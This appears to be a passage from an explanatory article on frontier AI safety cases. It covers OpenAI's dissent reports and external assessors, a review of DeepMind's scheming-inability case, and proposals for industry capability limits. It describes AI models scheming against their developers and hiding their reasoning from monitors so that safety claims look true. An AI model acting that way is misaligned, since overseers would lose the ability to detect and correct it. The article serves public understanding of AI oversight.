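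Researchers have suggested ways to prevent this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist that covers, for example, whether any step of the argument assumes its own conclusion, whether the team has looked for evidence against its claims, and whether someone on the team has the job of challenging them. OpenAI's dissent report does something similar, but its author works for the company and has to be willing to annoy the people running an expensive project.

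Staff may have become less willing to dissent. The three employees OpenAI dismissed in October included Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's reply that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Whoever is right, dissent reports are of little use if the staff who write them are afraid.

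In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well as senior managers. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, because the attempt shows what the model was trying to do.

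Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in another developer's safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found "important gaps and shortcomings" in that argument, given how much depended on the decision. The reviewers blamed the state of the field more than the company. They also worried that publishing criticism might discourage developers from sharing their safety cases, which is a real risk as long as sharing is voluntary.

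OpenAI's four outside assessors are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

How much confidence such claims justify depends on how they fit together. If a safety case needed all four, and each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the case would have a 66% chance of holding ($0.9^4$). If any one were enough, the case would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. In practice the claims aren't independent, because a model that hid its reasoning could make several of them look true when they were false. Apollo's staff will therefore need to examine the argument as well as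 the test results. They aren't allowed to publish anything based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it, but they may say when OpenAI has refused.

On 30 November the company proposed extending the principle to the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set level of capability. OpenAI wants to define the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is

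$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n},$$

so a model that typically gives the right word a one-in-eight chance scores 8, and lower scores are better. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that developers' scores are hard to compare and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because it calculated them with its own private code. A developer could therefore influence both the proof and the decision about when it has to supply any.

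OpenAI's proposal to limit AI capabilities doesn't say who would enforce the limits. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* compares it with a plan Dario Amodei had published a few hours earlier. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests by government agencies or authorised organisations, and outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using an especially advanced new model to improve the next generation. Under both plans, developers would supply evidence, but only Amodei's would require them to give it to someone with legal authority to check it.
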